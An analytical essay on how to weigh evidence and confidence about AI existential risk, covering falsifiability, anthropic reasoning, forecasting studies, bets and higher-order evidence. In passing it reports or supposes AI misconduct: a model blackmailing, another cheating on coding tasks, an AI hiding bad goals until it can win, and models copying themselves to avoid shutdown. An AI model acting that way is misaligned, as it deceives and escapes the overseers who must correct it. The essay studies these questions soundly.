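The 9.5% is 0.5 × 0.1 divided by (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95). The chances in the last two rows assume that someone has built a superintelligence.

So neither another year without a superintelligence nor rapid progress towards one changes the odds between the two claims. A government ban would be an exception, because early accidents might frighten governments into one if the danger were real. Somebody who gives the high-risk claim a 50% chance, and thinks a ban is twice as likely if that claim is true, should move to 67% if governments impose one.

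The 9.5% figure also depends on people having waited long enough. An AI with bad goals might cooperate for years, until it was sure of winning. If only half of each claim's risk falls in the first ten years, the chance of surviving those years is 55% on the 90% claim and 97.5% on the 5% claim, so surviving them lowers your credence in the 90% claim only to 36%. Pessimists should say in advance how long they would want to wait, because otherwise they could put off admitting they were wrong indefinitely.

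### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is unfalsifiable in practice. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and begin by noting that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world.

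Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about the AIs people already have. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods give AIs alien goals that only loosely match what the trainers want, so signs of this should be visible in current systems. But in the chapter that makes this case, Barnett and colleagues found a dialogue between two aliens, some stories about an invented company, and almost no research.

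Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in an online appendix, including blackmail by one model, cheating on coding tasks by another, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings rather than alien ones, and that they are rare. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

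Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI's friendly manner weak evidence of good intentions, because companies train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave well, yet said each time that their theory allowed for it.

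The essay also disputes the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think training is closer to the way a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

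They also deny that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, in which developers can find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning is closer to theology than to science, because the two write at length about all-powerful beings that don't exist and end with a day of judgement.

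S.K., a Less Wrong user, copied the whole essay there and answered it passage by passage. S.K. thinks some of the behaviour really is alien, such as one ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals, which other models share. Grok's outburst required no trickery from users, only a badly written company instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. And if AIs do have human drives, that isn't reassuring, because humans have committed genocide.

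S.K. also thinks the absence of plots is easy to explain, because present models couldn't take over or survive without people and so would gain nothing by trying. To show how fixing problems gradually could fail, S.K. cites *AI 2027*, in which developers miss one model's bad goals because they can't read its reasoning, and its successor then turns against them.

The example from *AI 2027* is fiction, so it shows that repair could fail but not that it will. The explanation for the missing plots is better. If a weak AI with bad goals would behave just like a weak AI with good ones, we can't tell from its good behaviour which it is. But the same explanation limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude from their six cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbots of 2025 had an 80% chance of mostly behaving well if their theory was right, and a 95% chance if the rival theory was. Good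 behaviour then favours the rival by only 1.2 to 1, while bad behaviour would have favoured Yudkowsky and Soares by 4 to 1. They can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence, but only if the rival theory didn't also predict the bad behaviour. A theory that AIs pick up human faults from human writing did predict much of it.

"Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word, since building a superintelligence and surviving would count heavily against the thesis. But Barnett and colleagues do show that nobody has a decisive test to run beforehand. The same is true of the claim that a superintelligence would be safe, so the lack of a test can't make either claim less likely than the other. It does matter for confidence, because anyone at 99% needs strong evidence, and if present systems can't provide it, all of it has to come from theoretical arguments.

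Barnett and colleagues' view is easier to test soon. If they are right about the middle ground, developers should keep catching the faults of AIs that can partly resist control, and those faults should become rarer as AIs become more capable. If the faults instead become harder to detect, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Neither side has said how likely it thinks each outcome is.

### Warnings that came too early

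Some sceptics say that people worried about AI have already been proved wrong, because earlier models they raised the alarm about turned out to be harmless. Scott Alexander answers them in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten) by imagining a doctor who warns that an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is still fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that a prediction that something will happen eventually, and might happen now, hasn't failed if it doesn't happen now.

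He applies this to people who mock AI safety advocates for worrying first about models trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. Several readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the false alarms must be some evidence. One gave an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, and that each day is equally likely. After one quiet day you should still be about 99% sure, but after 990 you should be only about 50% sure.

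The same calculation works for computing power. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that AI becomes catastrophic somewhere in the next ten tenfold increases in training, with each increase equally likely to be the one:

| Safe increases so far | Credence that one of the ten is catastrophic | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 6 | 78% | 20% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |
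| 10 | 0% | |

Three false alarms barely lower a pessimist's overall credence in catastrophe, so Alexander is right that they don't refute it. They also make the next step look more dangerous, because fewer steps remain at which the catastrophe could happen. But the objectors are right that the credence should fall, and a pessimist who sets no upper limit on the level of AI capability at which catastrophe could happen would never have to give it up. One reader asked how many doses a doctor should watch before admitting that a drug is harmless. Nobody has established what level of AI capability would be catastrophic, so whoever gives the warning has to specify the range.

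Two other objections from the comments are harder to answer. Alexander's clearest examples, such as death from old age, are things everyone agrees will happen eventually, but with AI people disagree about whether the predicted event will happen at all. The pessimist's calculation also assumes that getting through one step safely doesn't help with the next. One reader thought people who had practised handling many AIs of one size would be better at stopping a larger one. If so, every safe step reduces the danger of the rest, and the last column of the table could fall instead of rising.

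It also matters what the warners said, including how likely they thought the danger was. If a model turns out to be harmless, a warning that gave a 2% chance of danger was hardly wrong, but one that gave an 80% chance was. One critic accepted that some predictions of AI danger had been falsified but, when a reader asked for an example, admitted not knowing where to find one.

### What survival can show

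People who cite humanity's record of survival may be told that we couldn't have observed anything else. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument, mainly about natural disasters. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in the past million years, and humanity had only a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the possible histories in which people survive, one in eleven (0.05/0.55) includes an eruption. Someone who took that share as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

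Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as the chance of surviving the disaster approaches zero, so they put "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. If they are right, our survival so far should give sceptics little comfort. Pessimists could even dismiss the one result that would count heavily against them, humanity surviving superintelligence, by replying that we could only be discussing the outcome if we had survived.

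Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't easily have observed anything else. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by eruptions, and Jill, who lives on Mars, which has no such risk. Jill would survive whatever happened on Earth, so if she learns that Earth has had few eruptions and no fatal ones, she should conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts, so he should agree with her.

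The mistake, Thomas argues, is to use only part of the evidence. Suppose the record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which people survived. Compare a rate of one eruption every two periods with a rate of one every eleven, keeping the 10% chance of surviving each eruption:

| Evidence | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | The low rate, by about 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was only one eruption | The high rate, by about 3.9 to 1 |
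| Both together | The low rate, by about 72 to 1 |

Getting heads once in 11 tosses of a coin would favour the low rate by the same 72 to 1, so the danger of the eruptions makes no difference. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues noticed that survivors see unusually few eruptions but forgot that survival is itself evidence of a low rate.

Thomas admits that this depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their credence to a known chance. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the effect, though its author says they are extremely uncertain. Still, the comparison with Jill is persuasive. If she watched people on Earth build a superintelligence and live with it, she would lower her credence in the 90% claim to 9.5%, and it is hard to see why the people on Earth shouldn't do the same.

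A short record of survival can be weak evidence of safety. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the chance of extinction were 1% a year, they would have had a 45% chance of surviving this long, so their survival is little evidence against a risk that high. It is very strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, which would have left them a 0.02% chance. There is no record yet for superintelligence.

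### The cost of answering

It is much easier to call somebody overconfident than to show that they aren't. Someone who gives a 90% credence in doom has to defend every step that leads to it, and a reader who has heard only the accusation may take the length of the defence as a sign of weakness. Critics can also have the harder task. Barnett and colleagues complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument for critics to answer, and that parables are hard to rebut because their claims are unclear.

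When a claim may never be checked, an accuser who gives no number can't be shown to be wrong. Barnett and colleagues call the thesis extreme, but a reader can't tell whether they would put the risk at 0.1% or 20%. The difference matters because, as S.K. points out, a 20% chance of genocide would still be a good reason not to build a superintelligence. Without a number, they could claim to have been right if everything went well, and after a disaster that left survivors, they could truthfully say that they had never said how unlikely it was.

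Critics who accuse pessimists of overconfidence would risk little by giving their own probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose someone builds one and people survive. On a base-10 log score, a critic who had said 10% loses only 0.05, while a pessimist who had said 99% loses 2. The critic's penalty would be much larger if it killed everyone, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. People who accuse sceptics of overconfidence have more to lose by giving a number. If a sceptic says 5%, the accuser says 50% and people survive, the sceptic loses 0.02 and the accuser loses 0.3. A sceptic should therefore be especially wary of "you can't be that sure it's safe" from somebody who won't say how dangerous they think it is.

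People can reasonably put as much effort into a reply as the accuser put into the accusation. They can answer a bare "you're overconfident" with a short question and save a long reply for someone who gives a number and a reason.

### Looking for earlier signs

The two sides could look for events in the next few years that would change their minds, rather than wait for the final result. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set out to find such events in a Forecasting Research Institute study that ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement.

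| Median participant | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent over eight weeks | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of catastrophe, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the gap. The small change in estimates was only partly due to the discussion. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

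The participants then searched for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would narrow their disagreement. The best question was whether an independent evaluator, such as the testing group METR, would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

That figure is an average over both possible answers, so it doesn't show how much an unlikely answer could change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of the better questions with someone who starts at 1%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and otherwise it would fall to 0.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that a much better question is unlikely to exist, because if two people knew of an event that would settle their disagreement, and both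 expected the same answer, they would already disagree less.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technology and actual attempts by AIs to gain power. Faster economic growth or better test scores would not have changed either group's views much. So another theoretical argument probably won't persuade a sceptic, nor will another year of modest growth persuade a pessimist.

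The study has limits besides its size. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population tiny or extremely poor for a million years. One reader thought extinction was about five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes, and the definition could exclude some of those outcomes, such as a permanent takeover that leaves many people alive. Even when the questions are due to be resolved in 2030, it will still be unclear how much accurate answers should increase trust in a forecast about 2100.

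McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find better questions for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and what would matter next if those events happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers, with a branch for each outcome. The interviews produced 75 questions.

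Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to score how much a forecaster would learn from the answer to each question, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. An event that would change someone's mind completely still scores low if it is very unlikely.

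| Question | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI after it seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
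| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | | 0.28% |

Questions from the interviews with answers due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, which suggests that many public forecasts about AI hardly bear on the risk. But forecasters would learn only about 6% of what they want to know from even the best question, and they would learn most of that only after a disaster. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the eight forecasters were fairly sceptical, made some judgements very quickly, and had to compare tiny probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast several of the questions, and the one about 5,000 survivors stays open until 2100.

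### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another method doesn't require an outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions.

The hope is that the easiest way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the truth yourself. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects careful work to lead everyone to the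 same number, the others can win only by doing it too.

In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters using this method were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 American covid policies by how many deaths they would prevent.

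They discuss several ways it could go wrong. For example, people might all be lazy together, or a forecaster might ignore a fact that nobody else knows. They suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

Large teams don't solve the main problem for AI risk, which is that the method can reward you for hiding your view. If you are convinced that the risk is 50% but expect the other group to say 1%, your best answer is close to 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records shouldn't expect each other to be biased, but on AI risk each side thinks that the other is. A panel that shares a mistake will also score well. The experiment can't rule this out for a question about 2100, because its own questions had answers soon enough to check. *Improving Judgments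 of Existential Risk* also cautions that the method's gains might be modest and limited to plans one to five years ahead.

### Betting on the end of the world

A normal bet on extinction is pointless because a winning pessimist could never collect. The optimist can solve this by paying first. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

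The bet is weaker evidence of either man's beliefs than it seems. Doubling your money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was really a loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid if the world ended either. He is right financially, because a pessimist who could borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better with the bank loan than with the bet, however high their p(doom).

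Yudkowsky also said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. In 2016 he had lost two large bets, that the Go program AlphaGo would lose its match against Lee Sedol and that Trump would lose the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan announced that Greg Colburn had taken the same kind of bet. Colburn gets $250 now and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Because less than four years remained, he is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation. Caplan wrote that nobody else had accepted since 2017, and that he had never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks people who took their pessimism seriously would.

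Asking why someone hasn't borrowed heavily is a fair challenge to a person who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but not to a person who is 20% sure, because the debt would ruin them in the other 80% of cases. It also doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence and doesn't include a date. They can be close to certain of that claim and still expect to be alive in 2030.

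A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post described a bet that comes closer to that claim. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he thinks the chance of that is below 1%. But if people survive a superintelligence, the two may disagree about whether its goals were wrong, and Yudkowsky could say that its good behaviour proves they weren't.

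Bets are easier to make on outcomes that people will be around to see. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with a $5,000 stake on whether AI will have dramatically changed the world economy, for good or ill, by the end of 2044. One way for Karnofsky to win is for the world economy to reach several times a set size, and Caplan is the judge. Either man could collect, but a booming economy would be much better evidence of how powerful AI had become than of whether it would kill anyone.

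## Weighing evidence about the reasoner

When nobody can check a claim soon, people often criticize the person who made it. They say that worried researchers talk mostly to one another, that AI company staff own shares in their employers, or that sceptics are too proud to change their minds. These remarks are evidence only about how reliable somebody is, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should change that person's mind about the subject itself.

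A standard example of evidence about the reasoner comes from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008). A pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed. Pilots have crashed after confidently making terrible decisions in this state. Elga thinks she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if it is flawless, because she now has reason to think she broke her own standards of good reasoning.

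The pilot's altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a believer is. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. It also matters only to her, since a colleague on the ground who reads the same gauges has no reason to doubt his own calculations when she is short of oxygen.

People can feel that their judgment is sound when it is impaired, as pilots can feel fine while hypoxic. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) imagines learning that people like him mark papers differently depending on the name at the top, without noticing that they do it. If he refused to mark anonymously because he felt sure that his marks were fair, he would be ignoring the evidence. Similarly, if someone moves to a city full of worried AI researchers and becomes worried, saying "I don't feel any pressure" doesn't rule out that social pressure influenced them.

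### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationists think that people should be as confident in a conclusion as they are reliable at reaching conclusions of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives one version, which the philosopher Roger White called the Calibration Rule: your credence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself before drawing it. Suppose a pilot calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel, but pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Under this rule, she should be 50% sure that she has enough fuel, even though her gauges support 99%.

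The log score shows why this is good advice on average. Suppose 100 pilots do the calculation in thin air and 50 get it right. If they all stay 99% sure, their average score is about −1.0, compared with −0.3 if they all drop to 50%. The 50 who are right would score better by ignoring the warning, but they can't tell that they are right.

The rule needs care when one answer was much more likely than the other from the start. Suppose a forecaster answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whichever answer is true, and predicts a disaster that had a 5% chance beforehand. Our credence in the disaster should then be about 17%, because at these rates false alarms outnumber correct predictions of disaster. So the fact that a forecaster is usually right doesn't by itself justify a high p(doom).

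People also have to judge a reasoner's reliability without using the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise the pilot could argue that the thin air hasn't affected her because she concluded there was enough fuel, and there is. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. In the AI debate, a worried researcher breaks it by saying that sceptics must be poor reasoners because they can't see the danger, and a sceptic breaks it by saying that anyone with a p(doom) of 50% has obviously lost their judgement. Either could properly cite the other's record on settled forecasts, mistakes in their other work, or a motive for bias.

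Independence has a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, you must give up a belief unless you have independent reason to trust yourself. Few people could then keep their moral beliefs, because they would have to show that they are good judges of morality without relying on any moral belief. Under the weak form, you need to revise a belief only if you have independent reason to think that you are mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova argue that only the weak form avoids general scepticism. If they are right, somebody who asks "How do you know you aren't biased?" hasn't yet given you a reason to revise your belief, and would need to offer independent evidence that you are biased.

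### Kelly and Lasonen-Aarnio

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that such principles make the original evidence irrelevant once people know each other's opinions. Suppose two equally able people study the same evidence, which in fact supports a credence of 20%. One judges it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If each must give both opinions equal weight, they both move to 50%. Kelly agrees that the second person should lower their credence and that the first may have to raise theirs a little. He finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one made a mistake.

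His other example is worse for the calibrationist. The evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and after comparing notes they settle on 80%. If only their opinions count, 80% is now the reasonable credence, even though they reached it by misreading the evidence and then agreeing with each other. In the same way, worried colleagues could make a high estimate of doom reasonable just by agreeing with one another, and a room of engineers who all think the idea is silly could do the same for a low estimate.

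Christensen replies that someone who handles every step well is still more rational than someone who misreads the evidence and then adjusts for the disagreement. That seems right, but it accepts part of Kelly's point, since the original evidence must still matter if we can use it to judge which person is more rational. Kelly thinks people should believe what their total evidence supports, which includes the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it.

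The two sides agree on one important case, in which a person has only opinions as evidence. Kelly thinks the opinions then settle what that person should believe, just as two equally good thermometers settle what to think about the temperature when you have nothing else to go on. Many readers of the AI debate are close to that situation, because they can't judge whether gradient descent tends to produce alien goals. Most of the evidence they can use is about the reliability of the people arguing.

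Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, goes further than Kelly. She supposes that one correct rule tells the pilot to believe the result of a valid calculation, and another tells the pilot to drop any belief that probably came from bad reasoning. A further rule could settle which one to follow, but the pilot might get evidence that she is misapplying that rule too, and then she would need another. Either she needs an endless series of rules, or some rule stays binding whatever evidence she gets that she is misapplying it. If one rule can have that status, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no clear reason to deny it to the ordinary ones.

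She concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has strong evidence that it isn't. She still considers a pilot who ignores the altitude unreasonable, because people with that habit will often end up with false beliefs. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that her main argument fails against some theories on which evidence of irrationality counts against a belief.

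Miriam Schoenfield offers a way to accept both views, which the encyclopedia also describes. If you need to leave home at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to carry out is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make is to leave at 10. Likewise, the best policy to carry out is to believe whatever the evidence supports, but the best policy for people who misjudge evidence to adopt is one that allows for their errors. When critics call a pessimist overconfident, they may mean that the evidence doesn't support a 99% chance of doom, or that people reason too fallibly to adopt a policy that allows such confidence. A better argument for doom would answer only the first criticism.

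### When the principle applies to itself

The claim that experts on AI risk are unreliable often applies to the person making it. A sceptic who says that nobody can reason reliably about superintelligence also undermines their own confidence that it would be safe. A pessimist who says that everyone in AI plays down the danger to protect their career casts doubt on their own judgment too if they also work in AI.

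This doesn't make either claim false. A co-pilot breathing the same thin air may be right that neither pilot should trust their calculations. But then he can't keep trusting his own, and both should return to what they had reason to believe before they started calculating.

Calibrationism seems to have the same trouble, because philosophers disagree about it. Christensen calls the general idea Modest Believing, the view that rational confidence reflects the evidence of one's own fallibility. This is an interesting philosophical claim, and philosophers have a poor record of agreeing on those, so anyone who accepts it should doubt it. Some critics think this creates a loop, in which someone who follows the principle comes to doubt it and so reverses the changes they made because of it. One of those changes was the doubt, so they believe the principle again and have to start over.

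Elga suggested exempting the principle from itself, so that people would doubt their other controversial views but stay fully confident in this one. Christensen objects that this is hard to square with modesty, because the modest person would have to explain how she found the truth about rationality when so many other philosophers missed it.

He defends a different answer with an invented student called Modini. She starts out 95% sure of her solution to a well-known puzzle in decision theory, then drops to 75% when she learns that many experts reject it. Later she meets older students, who seem to know more philosophy than she does and who hold that a rational person trusts her own mind and ignores evidence that she might be fallible. Modini modestly concludes that they are probably right about rationality, but she stays at 75% even though that is irrational by their standard.

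Many philosophers think nobody can rationally hold a belief while judging it irrational. A natural defence of Modini is that she cares more about accuracy than rationality, and expects 75% to be more accurate. Christensen used to rely on this defence but now thinks it fails in some cases. The older students might also persuade her to measure error as the absolute difference between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. At 75%, she would expect an error of 0.375 if she stays there and 0.275 if she moves to 95%. By that measure she should expect 95% to be more accurate, although moving to it would plainly be a mistake.

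His final, simpler answer is that the pilot doesn't need a theory of rationality or accuracy to respond to the thin air. She only needs to know that people with hypoxia often become very sure of wrong answers. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually comes with evidence of this sort, which is the reason to change the belief. Where it is missing, as with Modini, calling a belief irrational gives no reason to change it.

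This is a good answer to the charge that modesty is incoherent, though it doesn't show that modesty is correct. Lasonen-Aarnio, who rejects the principle, agrees with the central step, that having reason to believe a rule is flawed is different from having reason to stop following it. She suspects that some objections to modesty come from confusing the two.

Christensen's answer suggests that an accusation of overconfidence is more useful when it includes evidence about how reliable the person's reasoning is. If people who reached their views in the same way were known to have been wrong half the time, telling a worried person so would give them a reason to lower a 60% p(doom), whereas calling the estimate unscientific only labels it.

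### The dispute over modesty

People in the AI debate had their own version of this argument in 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked "modest epistemology" in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that whole professions go wrong in predictable ways when nobody in them gains by getting the answer right, and that a careful outsider can recognise some of these cases. His examples included Japan's central bank, which he thought had kept money too tight for years, and his partner's winter depression, which he treated with far more light bulbs than doctors usually recommend. He also thought people who keep asking "Who am I to disagree?" learn to distrust good reasoning.

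Gregory Lewis, who worked on the risk of biological catastrophes, took nearly the opposite position in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and that expert opinion should settle almost every question. He posted the essay on Less Wrong as Thrasymachus, where a commenter warned that Yudkowsky was criticizing more than this strong version of modesty.

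Lewis's best argument concerns track records. He accepts that mavericks are sometimes right, but thinks even good ones, though right more often than chance, are wrong more often than not. Suppose, with invented figures, that bold thinkers of Yudkowsky's quality are right 30% of the time, and that when they are wrong, the researchers' median of 5% is a fair estimate of doom. A reader who can't judge the arguments would then give 30% weight to Yudkowsky's 99% and 70% weight to the median, and arrive at about 33%. The same calculation for an equally good maverick who says 0.1% gives about 3.5%. Each maverick changes the reader's estimate, but leaves it far from their own.

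Yudkowsky's defence requires that experts do go wrong in the way he describes and that he can tell when. His examples support the second condition only weakly, since in the Japan case he sided with some economists against others, and the light-bulb treatment was tried on one patient. But the average record of mavericks is a guide for people who know nothing else about the case, and someone who has found a particular gap in the experts' reasoning does know more. Lewis answers that most people who think they have found such a gap are mistaken, and that they can find out by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

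Modesty can lead to extreme probabilities as well as middling ones. When the philosopher Carl Shulman challenged Lewis to apply his rule to hard cases, Lewis gave a 10% chance that God exists, because so many thoughtful people believe in one, but only a one in 100,000 chance that cold fusion (nuclear fusion at room temperature) has ever happened, because almost all physicists reject it. So a sceptic could be modest and still give doom a one in 100,000 chance if the relevant experts agreed on roughly that figure, but they don't.

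It is also hard to say who the relevant experts are. Lewis gives the example of the early 1940s, when specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that it was coming. The question seemed to be about explosives but depended on physics. For AI, the candidates include people who build the systems, people who study how to control them, economists and superforecasters. Lewis suggests looking at whether one group changed its mind after talking to the other. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its tournament, neither group changed its view much. In such cases he advises having little confidence in any answer, which counts against both 99% and 0.1%.

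Lewis's rule, like Christensen's, gives its followers reason to doubt it. Lewis admits that few philosophers hold a view as strong as his, so a modest person should probably give it up. He proposes to be modest about everything except modesty, which he calls inelegant. He might not need the exception, since on Christensen's account he could doubt his rule and still follow it.

Lewis also worries that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. He therefore distinguishes between the view a person reaches through their own reasoning and the view they hold after considering everyone else's. Yudkowsky could argue forcefully that the chance of doom is 99%, yet privately bet at much lower odds because so many able people disagree. Garfinkel aims his complaint about Yudkowsky's record at people who skip this step and adopt another person's 99% as their own.

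### Accusing each side of bias

Everyone in this debate has a motive that somebody can hold against them:

| Who | The suspicion | What it would make them say more often |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on AI risk | They chose the field because they were already worried, and their friends are worried too | That the risk is high |
| Staff of AI companies | Their income depends on the technology going ahead | That the risk is manageable, or that AI is so powerful that it must be dangerous |
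| Public sceptics | They have said for years that the fears are silly | That the risk is negligible |

An accuser has to say what a motive would lead someone to claim before hearing what the person says, because a motive that could explain any statement is not evidence about a particular one. For example, if a company's head plays down the danger of AI, a critic can say that he is protecting his business. If he says there is a 25% chance of things going really badly, another critic can say that he is advertising how powerful his product is.

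Sempere gives the fullest account of social pressure among people worried about AI, mostly from personal experience. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to become more worried, and Sempere suspects that local leaders treat short timelines and high risk as the mark of a rational person. Sempere also took part in a rationality camp for young people and was disturbed by how easily they took up strange ideas once they were away from their normal lives. Isolation makes people more receptive to both true and false ideas, so newcomers' agreement is weak evidence that the ideas are true. Sempere also describes meeting someone who did badly on a calibration tool and put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%. These are anecdotes, and Sempere warns that the people described may no longer hold these views.

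Elga's paper helps answer how much such pressure should matter. He imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard, went to Oxford, and came to accept a philosophical distinction that he would have rejected at Harvard. If Oxford made him too trusting of the local experts, so that he accepted arguments with flaws he would normally catch, he should become less confident. If Oxford instead gave him different standards, and he applies them without error, Elga thinks the coin gives him no special reason for doubt, because anybody could have ended up with bad standards, with or without a coin toss.

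The same test works for someone whose p(doom) rose from 10% to 60% after a year in Berkeley. They could imagine a stranger using the arguments that persuaded them, but in support of a conclusion their friends dislike. If the arguments now seem badly flawed, it was their friends who persuaded them. A sceptic at an AI company can try the test on the arguments for continuing the company's work. Elga's treatment of different standards is less reassuring, because someone who learns that a coin toss determined their standards, and that equally careful people have different ones, may reasonably feel that this is more than a general worry about error.

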